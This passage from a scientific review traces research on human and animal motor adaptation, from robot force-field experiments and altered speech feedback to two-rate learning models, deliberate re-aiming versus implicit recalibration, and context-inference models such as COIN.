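Whichever synapses change, a theory of adaptation also has to predict how much a person improves on each trial and what remains after the improvement seems to have gone. Much of the progress between 1994 and 2010 came from experiments in which people reached for targets while a robot pushed on their hand. A robot can change the forces from one reach to the next and measure how hard the person pushes back, which is impossible with prisms.

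### Learning the forces of a robot arm

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, had eight people hold the handle of a light robot arm and move it to targets 10 cm away in eight directions. They first practiced with the motors off, and then the robot began to push on the hand in proportion to the hand's speed. On a reach lasting half a second, the push would peak at just under 6 newtons, about the weight of 600 grams. There was no push when the hand was still, so people couldn't tell whether the robot would push until they started to move.

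The first reaches in the force field veered off course, stopped, and then hooked back towards the target. Over the course of 1,000 reaches, the paths became nearly as straight as before, although participants had not been told to move in straight lines. Some people reported intense effort during the first 250 reaches. By the end, many said they were "not feeling" the field any more.

They could have done this by tensing opposing muscles to stiffen the arm, or by learning to predict the robot's forces and push against them. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi calculated that an arm about three times as stiff as usual would perform almost perfectly in the field. To find out which explanation was right, the experimenters turned the field off without warning on about one reach in ten. A stiff arm would have gone straight, but an arm pushing against an expected force would have veered to the other side.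 People's arms veered along paths that roughly mirrored their first errors, and these aftereffects grew with practice.

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi also moved each person relative to the robot, so that the hand worked well to the left of the practised area. The aftereffects were still there, although people had never met the field in that area. This showed that people had not only memorised which force went with which position and speed, because such a memory should have produced no aftereffect in a new place.

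They then compared two fields in the new place. One pushed the hand in the same directions as the field on the right had, while the other produced the same turning forces at the shoulder and elbow. Because the arm was now bent differently, the two fields pushed the hand nearly at right angles to each other. All eight people did better in the field that matched at the joints, including those who had practised in a field defined by its push on the hand. Someone who learned the forces of stirring thick paint in terms of their joints would therefore expect the wrong forces after moving the tin.

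*What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?* (2022) derived the paths that classical models predict after the field is removed, which are close to mirror images of the first errors. The paths of its 22 participants did not match these predictions. People may be learning something more complicated than a force that cancels the robot's, but stiffening alone still can't explain why there is an aftereffect at all.

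### Speakers and songbirds that hear themselves wrongly

People also adapt to altered feedback from their own speech. Houde and Jordan built a device that changed how speakers heard their own voices, much as prisms change what people see, and published the main result in 1998. In the full account, *Sensorimotor Adaptation of Speech I* (Houde and Jordan, 2002), eight male students whispered words such as "pep" into a microphone and heard themselves through earphones 16 milliseconds later. They whispered because normal speech also reaches the ear through the bones of the skull, and that sound can't be altered.

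A computer changed the formants (the resonant frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another) in what the students heard themselves say. The vowels in "seat", "hit", "get", "hat" and "pop" form a series, and the computer moved the sound two steps along it. When the students said "pep", half of them came to hear something like "peep" and the other half something like "pop". The shift built up over 20 minutes and then stayed at full strength for more than an hour.

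On average, the students moved their own vowel about one step the other way, which removed half of the error. They kept part of this correction when loud noise stopped them from hearing themselves, so they weren't just adjusting each vowel as they heard it. Some compensated almost completely and others hardly at all. None reported noticing the altered sound or any change in their speech, which makes a deliberate strategy unlikely. *Adaptation in Speech Motor Control*, by Houde and Jordan, reported that the correction also spread to words the students had never heard altered, both with the same vowel ("peg") and with different vowels ("pip" and "pap").

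When the students returned about a month later for a control session with normal feedback, their whispered vowels were still shifted about 0.4 of a step from their pre-experiment values, in the direction of the correction they had learned. A general drift in how they whispered can't explain this, because the two halves of the group had learned opposite corrections. Houde and Jordan suggest that people may control whispering partly separately from ordinary speech. If so, a month of talking would have done little to undo the learning, since people seldom whisper.

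Adult songbirds also correct their voices, but much more slowly. Sober and Brainard (2009), in *Adult birdsong is actively maintained by error correction*, fitted Bengalese finches with headphones that played their song back to them a semitone (about 6%) higher or lower. Over two weeks, the birds shifted their pitch in the opposite direction by an average of about 40% of the change. When the experimenters removed the shift, the song returned to its old pitch over the following weeks. Nobody had rewarded the birds for any particular pitch, so they must have been comparing what they heard with some lasting internal standard.

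The birds were physically able to adapt further, since they changed their pitch by a full semitone or more when the researchers increased the shift gradually. Their adaptation may have been incomplete because some unaltered sound reached their ears through bone, or because they relied partly on how singing felt. Forgetting could also explain incomplete adaptation, in both birds and people. If a learner loses a little of its correction between attempts, its performance will level off when what it learns from each error only replaces what it has just forgotten.

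### What one learning rate cannot explain

A simple learner of this kind keeps a single number, its current correction, and updates it after every trial:

correction(next) = A × correction + B × error

A is the fraction of the correction that carries over to the next trial, and B is the learning rate. With suitable values, this equation gives a reasonable learning curve and an aftereffect. But one number holds everything the learner has kept from the past, so a learner whose correction has returned to zero is in the same state as one that has never experienced the perturbation.

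Savings and spontaneous recovery contradict this, because both begin when performance looks normal. Two other well-documented findings conflict with the equation. In interference, a person who has learned one force field learns the opposite one more slowly, even when learning is measured only from the point where the first adaptation has disappeared. In fast unlearning, people lose an adaptation faster than they acquired it, whereas the equation uses the same rate for both.

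Kojima and colleagues found savings in monkeys adapting their eye movements, and proposed that one mechanism makes the movements larger and another makes them smaller. This explains savings because both mechanisms can contribute to relearning, while only one contributes to first learning. But the proposal also predicts that learning the opposite adaptation is faster than first learning, and it is actually slower.

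### Two processes that share one error

Smith and colleagues proposed in 2006 that the two processes differ in speed instead of direction. Both receive the same error, and the person's behaviour depends on their sum:

S(next) = 0.992 × S + 0.02 × e

F(next) = 0.59 × F + 0.21 × e

output = S + F

e = perturbation − output

S is the slow state and F is the fast state. The numbers are the best fit to the force-field experiment. An output of 1 means the person cancels the perturbation completely.

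| Process | Kept from trial to trial (95% interval) | Learned from each error (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.992 (0.990–0.994) | 0.02 (0.013–0.025) |
| Fast | 0.59 (0.43–0.76) | 0.21 (0.10–0.35) |

The fast process learns about ten times as much from an error as the slow process does, but without further errors it loses half of what it has learned in one to two trials. The slow process takes about 86 trials to lose half. The uncertainty intervals for the fast process are wide, so its exact values matter less than the difference between the two processes.

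Suppose a perturbation of size 1 begins and stays on. On the first trial, the output is zero and the error is 1, so the slow state becomes 0.02 and the fast state 0.21. The fast state peaks at about 0.32 within five trials and then declines because the errors that sustain it shrink. The slow state overtakes it after about 24 trials.

Learning stops when each process gains as much from the remaining error, e, as it forgets. For the slow state, this means 0.008 × S = 0.02 × e, so S = 2.5e. For the fast state, 0.41 × F = 0.21 × e, so F is about 0.51e. The output is the sum of the two states, about 3.01e. Since the error is 1 minus the output, e is about 0.25. The output therefore settles near 0.75, of which the slow state contributes about 0.62.

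| Stage | Trials into the stage | Slow state | Fast state | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation of +1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | 10 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| | Settled | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Perturbation of −1 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| | 4 | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.01 |
| Error held at zero | 1 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| | 4 | 0.49 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| | 8 | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
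| | 90 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

After four reversed trials, the slow state still holds most of the first adaptation, but the fast state now offsets it in the opposite direction. The two almost exactly cancel, so the output is close to zero and the learner appears to have forgotten everything.

The four findings follow from this hidden mismatch. Savings occurs if the original perturbation now returns, with the output reaching 0.65 after three trials, compared with 0.36 during first learning. Interference occurs if the reversed perturbation continues instead, because the slow state opposes the new learning. After ten more trials the output has reached only −0.16, whereas a fresh learner would have reached 0.43 in the first direction after ten trials.

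The speed of unlearning depends on how long the training lasted. After ten trials, most of the adaptation is in the fast state, and the model loses about half of it on the first trial without the perturbation. After long training, most of the adaptation is in the slow state, and the model loses only about 31% of it on that first trial. Smith and colleagues thought this could explain why some experiments had found much faster unlearning than others.

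### Holding the error at zero

Spontaneous recovery was the riskiest prediction, because neither a single-rate learner nor the version of Kojima's model with equal rates in both directions produces it. To test it, the experimenters had to stop people from making errors. If they had turned the robot off, any force people still produced to counter the first field would have pushed their hands off course, and this error would have begun to erase the memory the experimenters wanted to measure.

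The error clamp avoids this problem. In the experiment with 14 people, its walls kept each hand within 0.6 mm of a straight line, so the error that drives learning stayed close to zero while the robot measured the sideways push.

The real test used 15 reversed trials instead of the four in the worked example. In the model, 15 reversed trials from the settled state bring the output down to −0.17 and leave only 0.27 in the slow state. When the error is then held at zero, the output rises to about 0.24 after nine trials. People's forces rebounded similarly over 10 to 20 trials, also starting from zero or slightly below.

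Seven people had learned a clockwise field first and seven a counterclockwise one, and both groups recovered whichever they had learned first. Testing both directions matters because Kojima's model can also produce a rebound if its two mechanisms forget at different rates, but it would always go in the same direction, regardless of which field the person had learned first.

The researchers had fitted the four values to these same data, so the close match in size and timing is less impressive than it looks. They did predict the rebound, its direction, and its quick rise and slow fade, all of which had already appeared in their earlier simulations with quite different values.

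### Predicting interference with the same numbers

A stronger test is to use the same values to predict a different experiment. Sing and Smith (2010), in *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference*, trained groups of people in one force field for 13, 41, 112, 230 or 369 trials and then switched them to the opposite field. They started measuring the second learning curve only when the sideways force had returned to zero. Otherwise, a group that had learned the first field better would have started the second with larger errors, which could have looked like slower learning.

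All five groups learned the second field more slowly than the first. Longer earlier training slowed learning more, but the effect levelled off after 15 to 40 trials, at a reduction of about 53%. The model, with its 2006 values unchanged, predicted a 54% reduction for the four longest durations and accounted for 91% of the variation between groups.

Longer training also produces a larger correction, which might itself be harder to reverse. To test this, Sing and Smith gave another group 230 trials in a field of half the strength. By the end, these people produced less sideways force than the group with 13 trials at full strength, but they suffered more interference. The interference therefore can't be due to the size of the correction, though a slow state that builds up with practice could explain it.

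The model also underestimated interference in the half-strength group, predicting 33% when the measured value was 62%. Its equations assume that learning is proportional to the size of the error, but other experiments show that learning levels off when errors become large. If the slow process levels off sooner than the fast one, small errors would train the slow process relatively better, which would explain the extra interference. This is a sensible change to the model, but Sing and Smith had not tested it.

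### Where the model fails

A single slow state can hold only one value, so if a field that pushes left alternates with one that pushes right, adaptation to one cancels adaptation to the other and the slow state stays near zero. People can learn both fields, however, when a reliable cue indicates which one is coming. *Between-Trial Forgetting Due to Interference and Time in Motor Adaptation* (2015) accounts for this by giving each task its own fast and slow states, and *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* (2020) reports spontaneous recovery of a different field for each of two cues.

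The model also can't produce savings after a long washout, because enough ordinary trials return both states to zero and leave no trace of the earlier learning. Consistent with this, Kojima's monkeys lost their savings when they made enough normal eye movements in between. But people who had adapted to a rotated cursor still relearned faster after a full washout, though the advantage was smaller than after training with the opposite rotation. Adjusting the model's four values can't fix this, because the equations are linear and the rates never change with experience.

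Takiyama, Hirashima and Nozaki (2015), in *Prospective errors determine motor learning*, proposed a model without separate fast and slow states. In their model, the brain stores each correction according to the size of the error it expects on the coming movement. Large expected errors at the start of training activate one set of memory elements, and small ones near the end activate another. Washout with small errors leaves the first set mostly unchanged, so it is available when large errors return. Their simulations reproduced interference, spontaneous recovery, and savings after a long washout.

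They also tested a new prediction. People first saw a cursor rotated by random amounts that changed every one, two or three trials. When they later faced a constant 30° rotation, those who had been able to predict their errors from the previous trial learned about twice as fast. A rebound under an error clamp is therefore good evidence that a single number can't describe the memory, but weaker evidence that the memory consists of one fast and one slow process.

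Even if there are two processes, behaviour alone doesn't show how they are connected. Smith and colleagues pointed out that the slow process might learn from the fast one instead of directly from the error, and that the two arrangements can produce identical behaviour. They also noted that a single neuron or synapse could have both rates, so the two processes need not be in separate brain areas.

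Orozco, Albert and Shadmehr (2021) looked for the two states in eye movements. In *Adaptive control of movement deceleration during saccades*, they made a target jump sideways while people's eyes were moving towards it. The second half of the eye movement, as the eye slowed down, adapted quickly and lost about 30% of its adaptation in a 30-second break. The first half adapted slowly and lost almost nothing. These looked like the fast and slow processes, but the losses during breaks also suggest that forgetting depends on time, which the 2006 equations leave out.

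But after a reversal, with errors held at zero, both halves of the movement recovered about 21% of their earlier adaptation. If the first half had expressed only the slow state, its adaptation should have declined steadily. Orozco and colleagues had to add a third state, shared by both halves, to explain the recovery.

The model is still useful for describing how illness changes learning. *Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Affects Fast But Not Slow Adaptive Processes* (2024) applied it to patients in a force field and found that they still showed spontaneous recovery. Their fast process learned from errors at about the normal rate but retained less from one trial to the next, and their slow process seemed unaffected. Since these patients have trouble with conscious memory, the result fits the suggestion that the fast process is at least partly a deliberate strategy.

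## Deliberate re-aiming and automatic recalibration (2006 to 2026)

The idea that quick learning is partly deliberate is older than the two-rate model. According to Petitet and colleagues, over some forty years most researchers looking for the brain mechanisms of prism adaptation assumed that people wearing prisms correct their errors in two ways. Strategic control is fast and takes mental effort, as when someone who keeps missing a cup decides to aim to one side of it. Spatial realignment is slow and automatic, and brings sight and the felt position of the limbs back into agreement. On this view, strategic control removes most of the early errors, while realignment produces the aftereffect.

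Petitet and colleagues find the scheme too vague to give numerical predictions. The scheme also implies that a strategy should help only in the task it was devised for. But in rotation experiments, strategies carry over to new targets better than automatic learning does. Researchers have kept the basic division, but now usually call the deliberate correction re-aiming and the automatic one implicit recalibration.

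### A correct strategy that stopped working

In 2006, Mazzoni and Krakauer's *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* set deliberate re-aiming against automatic recalibration. People bent the wrist to move a cursor towards one of eight targets spaced 45° apart on a circle. The experimenters rotated the cursor's movement 45° counterclockwise and let people miss twice. They then explained the rotation and told people to aim at the next target clockwise, so that the rotation would carry the cursor to the correct one.

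The trick immediately cut errors to nearly zero. But as people continued, the cursor landed farther and farther from the correct target and closer to the neighbouring one they were aiming at. Afterwards they all described their frustration, but none could say what had gone wrong.

Mazzoni and Krakauer attributed the cursor's drift off the target to the sensory prediction error, the difference between where people aimed and where the cursor went. This error was 45° even when the cursor hit the correct target, because people were aiming at the neighbouring one. If an automatic process corrects the error, it turns the hand further clockwise and so moves the cursor off the target.

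When people were asked to drop the strategy and aim straight at the correct target, with the rotation still on, they missed by 19° instead of 45°. After the rotation ended, their aftereffect averaged 14.4°, close to the 16.5° of a group that had learned the rotation without a strategy. The same people also practised aiming at the neighbouring target with a normal cursor, and went back to aiming straight within one movement, so a failure to stop aiming sideways can't explain the aftereffect.

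Mazzoni and Krakauer's conclusion that the motor system overrides explicit strategies is too strong as a general claim. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* confirms that automatic learning can override a strategy, but adds that people can change their strategy and rescue their performance. In the 2006 experiment, the two groups learned automatically at about the same rate over the first 24 movements, but by the end of training the group with the strategy had learned less. Their movements had also become more variable, perhaps because they were searching for another strategy.

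### Ways to separate them

In a rotation experiment, the hand's direction shows only the combined effect of re-aiming and recalibration. Researchers have since found several ways to separate the two.

| Method | What happens | What it is meant to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported aim | The person points to where they intend to reach, then reaches | Re-aiming directly, and automatic learning as reach minus aim |
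| Stop-aiming trials | The cursor disappears and the person goes straight for the target | Automatic learning |
| Clamped feedback | The cursor always misses by the same angle, and the person ignores it | Recalibration alone |
| Delayed feedback | The cursor appears a second or more after the reach | Learning without recalibration |
| Forced fast responses | The person has to move within about 250 milliseconds of seeing the target | Learning without deliberate aiming |

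In clamped feedback, a visual version of the error clamp, the cursor moves in a fixed direction, say 30° to the left, whatever the person does. The person knows this, so they have no reason to use a strategy, and their only task is to reach for the target. Yet over many reaches their hand drifts to the right.

The other methods have known weaknesses. Asking people to report their aim on every trial can change how much they rely on strategy. Stop-aiming trials measure recalibration at the target, but it is strongest around the direction in which the person was aiming. In one earlier study, automatic recalibration was about 13° near the usual aim and about 10° at the target.

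In *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation*, Chen and Taylor had 58 people learn a 45° rotation and tested whether strategy and automatic learning, measured separately, added up to total learning. They did not, even when people were tested at the place where they had been aiming. People who used more strategy did show less automatic learning, so the measurements have some validity. But the gap suggests that the methods are imprecise or that another process also contributes.

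### A ceiling on automatic learning

Under clamped feedback, the hand drifts by an average of 15° to 25° and then stops, although the cursor keeps missing by the same amount. This limit is about the same for a wide range of clamp sizes. Similarly, in an experiment by Bond and Taylor, people who had learned ordinary rotations of 15°, 30°, 60° or 90° all showed about the same aftereffect when they stopped re-aiming, which had supplied the rest of the correction.

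Those experiments lasted a single session each, but Stratton and the Innsbruck wearers had needed days to adapt. So Wilterson and Taylor had 12 people practise with a 45° rotation for an hour a day over five days, about 3,800 reaches in all (*Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, 2021). Before each reach, the participants tapped a screen to show where they were aiming.

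| | Re-aiming | Automatic learning | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | 28.1° | 16.7° | 44.8° |
| Day 5 | 30.7° | 13.9° | 44.7° |

On average, then, automatic learning did not take over from strategy, but people varied widely. By the fifth day, two seemed to compensate entirely automatically, five almost entirely by strategy, and the rest by a mixture of the two.

People probably don't differ this much. When everyone stopped aiming at the end of the fifth day, nobody had an aftereffect of 45°, which complete reliance on recalibration would produce, or of zero, which complete reliance on re-aiming would produce. One of the two people who seemed to rely only on recalibration later said they thought the rotation had been switched off. This person may have been aiming away from the target out of habit while tapping on the target itself to report their aim. If so, some re-aiming can become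 so routine that people stop reporting it, and the subtraction then includes it in recalibration.

### Which error drives recalibration

The drift that Mazzoni and Krakauer found seemed to show that recalibration responds to sensory prediction errors. The ceiling on recalibration does not fit this view easily. If the rates of learning and forgetting were fixed, a 60° rotation should produce three times as much recalibration as a 20° one.

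Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, proposed that automatic learning mostly responds to target errors instead. Re-aiming reduces the target error, so a person who uses more strategy leaves less error for the automatic process to learn from. Once learning has levelled off,

automatic learning = p × (rotation − strategy), where p = b / (1 − a + b)

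Here a is the fraction of automatic learning that carries over from one trial to the next, and b is its learning rate. If sensory prediction errors drove the learning, the strategy term would disappear, leaving only p × rotation.

Suppose a is 0.95 and b is 0.1, so p is two-thirds. A person who meets a 20° rotation with 5° of strategy will learn 10° automatically. If the rotation is 60° and the strategy 45°, the automatic part is still 10°, because the strategy has increased by as much as the rotation. This could be mistaken for a ceiling on automatic learning. If prediction errors drove automatic learning instead, it would be about 13° for the smaller rotation and 40° for the larger.

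Albert and colleagues found this pattern in existing data. In one data set, automatic learning stayed near 10° for rotations of 20°, 40° and 60°, while strategies grew by 95% of each increase in the rotation. They then raised the rotation from 15° to 60° in steps of 15° for 37 new participants. These participants used less strategy, which grew by only 55% of each increase, and their automatic learning rose with every step. In another data set, strategies grew by 53° when the rotation went from 60° to 90°, and automatic learning fell, as the equation predicts.

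The strategy figures came from subtracting automatic learning from total learning, which in itself creates part of the inverse relationship between strategy and automatic learning. Albert and colleagues repeated the analysis using total learning in place of strategy, and the predictions hardly changed.

The drift reported in 2006 is harder for Albert and colleagues to explain, because people's target error was zero when it began. They respond that people could see the neighbouring target they were aiming at, and that the gap between it and the cursor acted as an additional error. They accept that prediction errors also matter when there are several such landmarks on the screen.

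#### The felt position of the hand

*Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that both sides have focused too much on vision. It revives Charles Harris's idea that an arm comes to feel as if it is where the person sees it. In this account, when the cursor misses to the right, recalibration moves the hand left until it feels as if it is on the target.

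The shift in felt position is about 5° for rotations of both 15° and 30°, so this account predicts a ceiling that doesn't depend on the size of the rotation. On this account, a 5° shift can move the hand by 15° or more because the hand's felt position also depends on where the person meant to send it. If the actual position counts for 30% and the intention for 70%, a hand that is 10° to the left of the target feels only 3° to the left. The hand therefore has to move about 17° (5 ÷ 0.3) to cancel the 5° shift and feel on target.

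Tsay and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational. People whose felt hand position shifts more also tend to recalibrate more, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. Another difficulty is that people who have lost the sense of limb position adapt to rotated cursors much as others do.

Zhang, Wu and Wei (2026) defend a related idea in *Perceptual prediction error supports implicit process in motor learning*. They think the relevant error is the gap between where the hand seems to have gone and where the person was aiming. The cursor shifts the perceived direction of the hand toward itself, but it has less influence when the rotation is large. People tend to look near where they are aiming, so they see a far-off cursor only in peripheral vision and give it less weight.

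If the rotation in the 2006 experiment is increased from 45° to 90° and people aim 90° to the side to cancel it, the sensory prediction error doubles, and so does the additional error that Albert and colleagues proposed. Both theories therefore predict more drift. Zhang and colleagues found less drift with the 90° rotation (8.4°) than with the 45° rotation (13.2°).

In another experiment, 20 people worked out their own strategy for a 45° rotation. The experimenters then put a visible target where each person was already aiming. By Albert's account, this should have created a new error and more automatic learning, but automatic learning did not increase over 30 further trials. Zhang and colleagues also note that Albert's analysis mostly used the end of training. Early in training, large rotations produce much larger target errors than small ones, but not much more automatic learning.

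They also object to Tsay's account. Late in training with a 30° rotation, they asked people to point to where their hand seemed to have gone, and people still pointed an average of about 4° away from the direction they had aimed. If recalibration stopped when the hand felt right, this gap should have closed.

#### Errors of one's own making

An experiment from June 2026 is difficult for nearly every theory to explain. Kim, Darley and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating the behavioral and computational features of implicit motor learning*, gave 16 people small random rotations of up to 10° in either direction. The participants adapted reliably even to rotations of 1°, although in a separate session they needed a rotation of almost 4° to notice it. But they did not correct for equally large errors caused by the natural variability of their own movements.

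If target errors drove recalibration, a miss caused by a rotation should have the same effect as a miss caused by a stray hand. The same problem arises if the error is the gap between the hand's intended and felt directions, since people should feel that their hand has strayed. The model that best fitted everyone's adaptation directly compared where the cursor was seen with where the hand was felt, and corrected part of the difference. Even this model did not easily explain why adaptation levelled off at rotations of 6° and 10°.

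The comparison may also use information from the motor command. Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, had people steer a cursor by pushing on a handle that didn't move. The participants still adapted to clamped feedback, so recalibration does not require the limb to change position. Reward also seems to affect correction. According to *Successful reinforcement history suppresses explicit and implicit error corrections*, people who have recently succeeded correct less, both deliberately and automatically. Success might therefore change how strongly people respond to an error, rather than which error they respond to.

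Target error now seems the least likely signal to drive recalibration in the strict sense, the kind that continues under clamped feedback. Some comparison between the cursor and the hand is more plausible, but no proposal yet explains both why recalibration has a ceiling and why it doesn't respond to people's own random errors.

### When the usual correction makes things worse

Researchers also disagree about what the error changes. In the standard theory, errors update a forward model, which the brain then uses to plan the next movement. *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?* (Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith, 2021) argues that errors directly change the policy, which in people is whatever turns a goal into a motor command. On this view, after a miss to the left, the brain shifts the next command for that target to the right without first predicting anything.

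The two theories predict almost the same behaviour for rotations, but mirror-reversed feedback can distinguish them. Suppose the mirror line runs straight ahead and the hand strays 2° to the right, so that the cursor goes 2° to the left. A learner that corrects a fifth of each error in the usual way will move the hand further right, to 2.4°. This sends the cursor 2.4° to the left, and the error keeps growing by a fifth with every reach. A learner with a good forward model of the mirror would know that moving right sends the cursor left, and would move the hand left instead.

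People's automatic learning does make the errors grow, but so would a forward model that could only learn a constant sideways shift. The argument therefore depends on how errors develop over time and across targets, which Hadjiosif and colleagues say fits direct changes to the policy better. The brain may still use forward models for other purposes, such as tracking where the limbs are.

Wilterson and Taylor also gave 12 people five days of practice with a mirror. Each target required a reach 45° to one side of it. On the first day people aimed 40.5° to the side, and automatic learning pushed the hand another 8° in the same direction, so they overshot. By the fifth day the automatic part had fallen to 2.2°, no longer reliably different from zero, and people were solving the task almost entirely by re-aiming. In a few people the automatic part had changed direction and begun to help. Wilterson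 and Taylor estimate that the group average would change direction after 10 to 14 days if the trend continued at the same rate.

These results complicate the famous case of H.M., a patient who had lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and could not form new conscious memories. He still got better at drawing in a mirror from day to day, which psychologists took as proof that motor skills can grow without conscious knowledge. Tsay and colleagues (2024) object that although H.M. forgot each session afterwards, he could still have used a deliberate strategy during it. He probably did, because automatic learning initially works against people in a mirror task.

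### Aiming that people do not notice

Researchers in this debate have so far treated all learning that people can't switch off as one process. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments on savings, some of which found that automatic learning is faster the second time, and others that it is slower.

Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023), in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, traced the conflict to how long the learning lasts. They inserted one-minute breaks while 40 people learned a 30° rotation. The part of the learning that faded during a break came back faster when people relearned the rotation (savings), but none of it remained the next day. The part that survived a break was still there 24 hours later, but was weaker on relearning.

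In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed that the conflicting studies had measured two different processes: implicit recalibration and what they call implicit aiming, a change in where people aim that they don't recognise as a strategy. The evidence for implicit aiming comes from their experiment with a slowly growing rotation, in which they delayed feedback by 1.5 seconds to remove recalibration.

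The rotation grew to 25°, then to 70°, and then shrank back to 25°. When people tried to go straight to the target after each of these stages, their hands were off by 10.0°, 13.0° and 13.6°. The deviation hardly depended on the size of the rotation, which makes it less likely that people were still partly re-aiming, since they had re-aimed by a much larger angle for 70° than for 25°.

In a control experiment, people ignored a clamped cursor that also appeared after 1.5 seconds and didn't adapt at all. The delay had evidently removed recalibration, and the remaining learning seems to need an intention to hit the target. Another control ruled out a tendency to repeat recent movements as the explanation.

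#### What people believed about the cause

Wang and colleagues considered three possible explanations for implicit aiming: the strategy had become a habit, people had learned from the reward of hitting the target, or they had blamed part of the rotation on themselves. The effect of the instructions supports the last explanation.

A group that knew about the rotation beforehand had an aftereffect 6.4° smaller than in the original experiment, and a group that expected the hand to drift had one 9.2° larger. Habit and reward can't easily explain these differences, because the groups had made similar movements with similar success.

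Besides receiving different instructions, the group that expected a drift skipped an earlier demonstration with an obvious 70° rotation, which might have made them suspicious. Implicit aiming also may not be fully unconscious. Wang and colleagues call learning implicit if it persists when people try to go straight for the target, but someone who believes that their hand drifts might knowingly allow for the drift to go straight.

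#### Savings and short breaks

To test for savings, the experiment required people to start moving within about a quarter of a second of seeing the target, too soon to work out a strategy. They learned a 30° rotation, unlearned it and were then exposed to it again. They learned faster the second time with delayed feedback, which leaves only implicit aiming, but learned less the second time with an immediate clamped cursor, which leaves only recalibration.

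The contrast is striking, but one group tried to hit the target and unlearned the rotation with normal feedback, while the other ignored the cursor and unlearned with a clamp in the opposite direction. Avraham and Ivry had already found that opposite errors during washout seem to cause the weakening of recalibration, so the size of the difference may depend partly on the washout.

One-minute breaks weakened both implicit aiming and recalibration. Implicit aiming dropped by 6.8°, or about 35%, after the first break, but only by around 2° after each of the next two. Recalibration dropped by about 4° every time. How quickly learning fades is therefore not enough to tell the two apart.

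Wang and colleagues suggest that recalibration simply decays during a break, whereas implicit aiming drops because people become less sure that the rotation still applies. With more training they become more confident, so later breaks cause smaller drops. A model based on context inference, in which the learner works out which situation it is in, reproduced these shrinking drops and the savings. A model of the cerebellum without contexts reproduced the steady drops and weaker relearning seen in recalibration, but failed on the data from implicit aiming. Wang and colleagues could not test the context model on the recalibration data, because that model needs a cursor that responds to the hand.

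### Choosing an action and executing it

Wang and colleagues use these results to argue for dividing motor learning by purpose instead of by awareness. Some processes choose an action that will achieve the goal, and others help the body carry it out accurately. Re-aiming and implicit aiming are both ways of choosing an action, although people are aware of only re-aiming. Recalibration is part of execution and continues even when it spoils the result, as it did for the people who aimed at the neighbouring target in the 2006 study.

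The division helps explain several differences. Someone who switches from a mouse to a trackpad benefits from going straight back to what worked last time, so savings are useful in choosing an action. Muscles tire gradually, so a process that corrects for tiredness only has to follow the latest errors and gains little from storing old solutions.

The proposal may also help resolve the dispute over errors, though this goes beyond what Wang and colleagues tested. Albert's and Zhang's groups both measured automatic learning by asking people to stop aiming, so their measurements include implicit aiming as well as recalibration. Both groups found a lot of automatic learning when the rotation grew in steps. In Zhang's experiment it reached 26.3° at a rotation of 60°, compared with 12.7° when the whole rotation came at once. People might mistake small steps for a drift in their own arm.

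Some of the extra learning could therefore be implicit aiming, which depends on trying to hit the target and might well respond to target errors. Recalibration could still respond to a mismatch between the cursor and the hand. Repeating the stepwise experiment with feedback delayed by 1.5 seconds would test whether some of the extra learning is implicit aiming. If small steps still had an advantage, recalibration could not be the cause.

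Wang and colleagues measured each process under conditions designed to exclude the others, so how much each contributes to an ordinary reach is still unknown. They also can't yet say whether implicit aiming builds up separately from deliberate aiming. People may have a single aim during practice and divide it into a strategy and a correction for their own bias only when an experimenter asks them to stop.

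## Recognising a known situation instead of relearning it (1998 to 2026)

Barn owls can catch mice in complete darkness by ear. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. The owl's midbrain uses these timing differences to form a map of where sounds come from, aligned with a map of what the owl sees. In Eric Knudsen's laboratory at Stanford University, young owls grew up wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways. Over several weeks their map of sounds shifted too, so that a sound again matched the sight of its source. Adult owls that wore prisms for the first time adjusted much less.

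In 1998 Knudsen reported an exception. Some owls had adapted to prisms when young and had gone back to a normal map once the prisms were off. When they wore the same prisms again as adults, they readapted.

The old and new maps coexist. In 1999 Weimin Zheng and Knudsen used a drug to block inhibition in the midbrain of owls that had adapted to prisms, and cells there began to respond to the time differences they would normally respond to. The normal inputs had survived but were suppressed by inhibition. In 2005 Knudsen's group found that the nerve fibres of the learned map also survived long after the owls had returned to normal hearing.

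A brain can therefore keep a mapping that it isn't using. But the owls took weeks to switch mappings, and people often have to find the right one almost at once.

### From paired models to inferred contexts

When you lift a milk carton, it may be full or empty. In a theory that Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato proposed in 1998, later called MOSAIC, one forward model predicts how a full carton would respond to your command and another predicts how an empty one would. *Tutorial Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Robotic Manipulation for Space Debris Salvage* explains that each forward model is paired with a controller that generates commands suited to the same situation. If the carton shoots upwards, the "empty" model has made the better prediction. That model and its controller then get most of the control over the movement and do most of the learning, so your knowledge of full cartons barely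 changes.

The designer of a MOSAIC system had to fix the number of pairs in advance. In 2021 James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Wolpert removed this limit in a model called COIN, short for contextual inference. *Structuring the World* (Tabas, Fiser and colleagues, 2026), an overview that Lengyel co-wrote, explains that a learner is rarely told when the situation has changed, and has to work out whether the present one is new or which earlier one has returned. COIN addresses this problem by calculating a probability for each possibility. This process, called context inference, determines which memories the learner creates, changes and uses.

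### One trial, step by step

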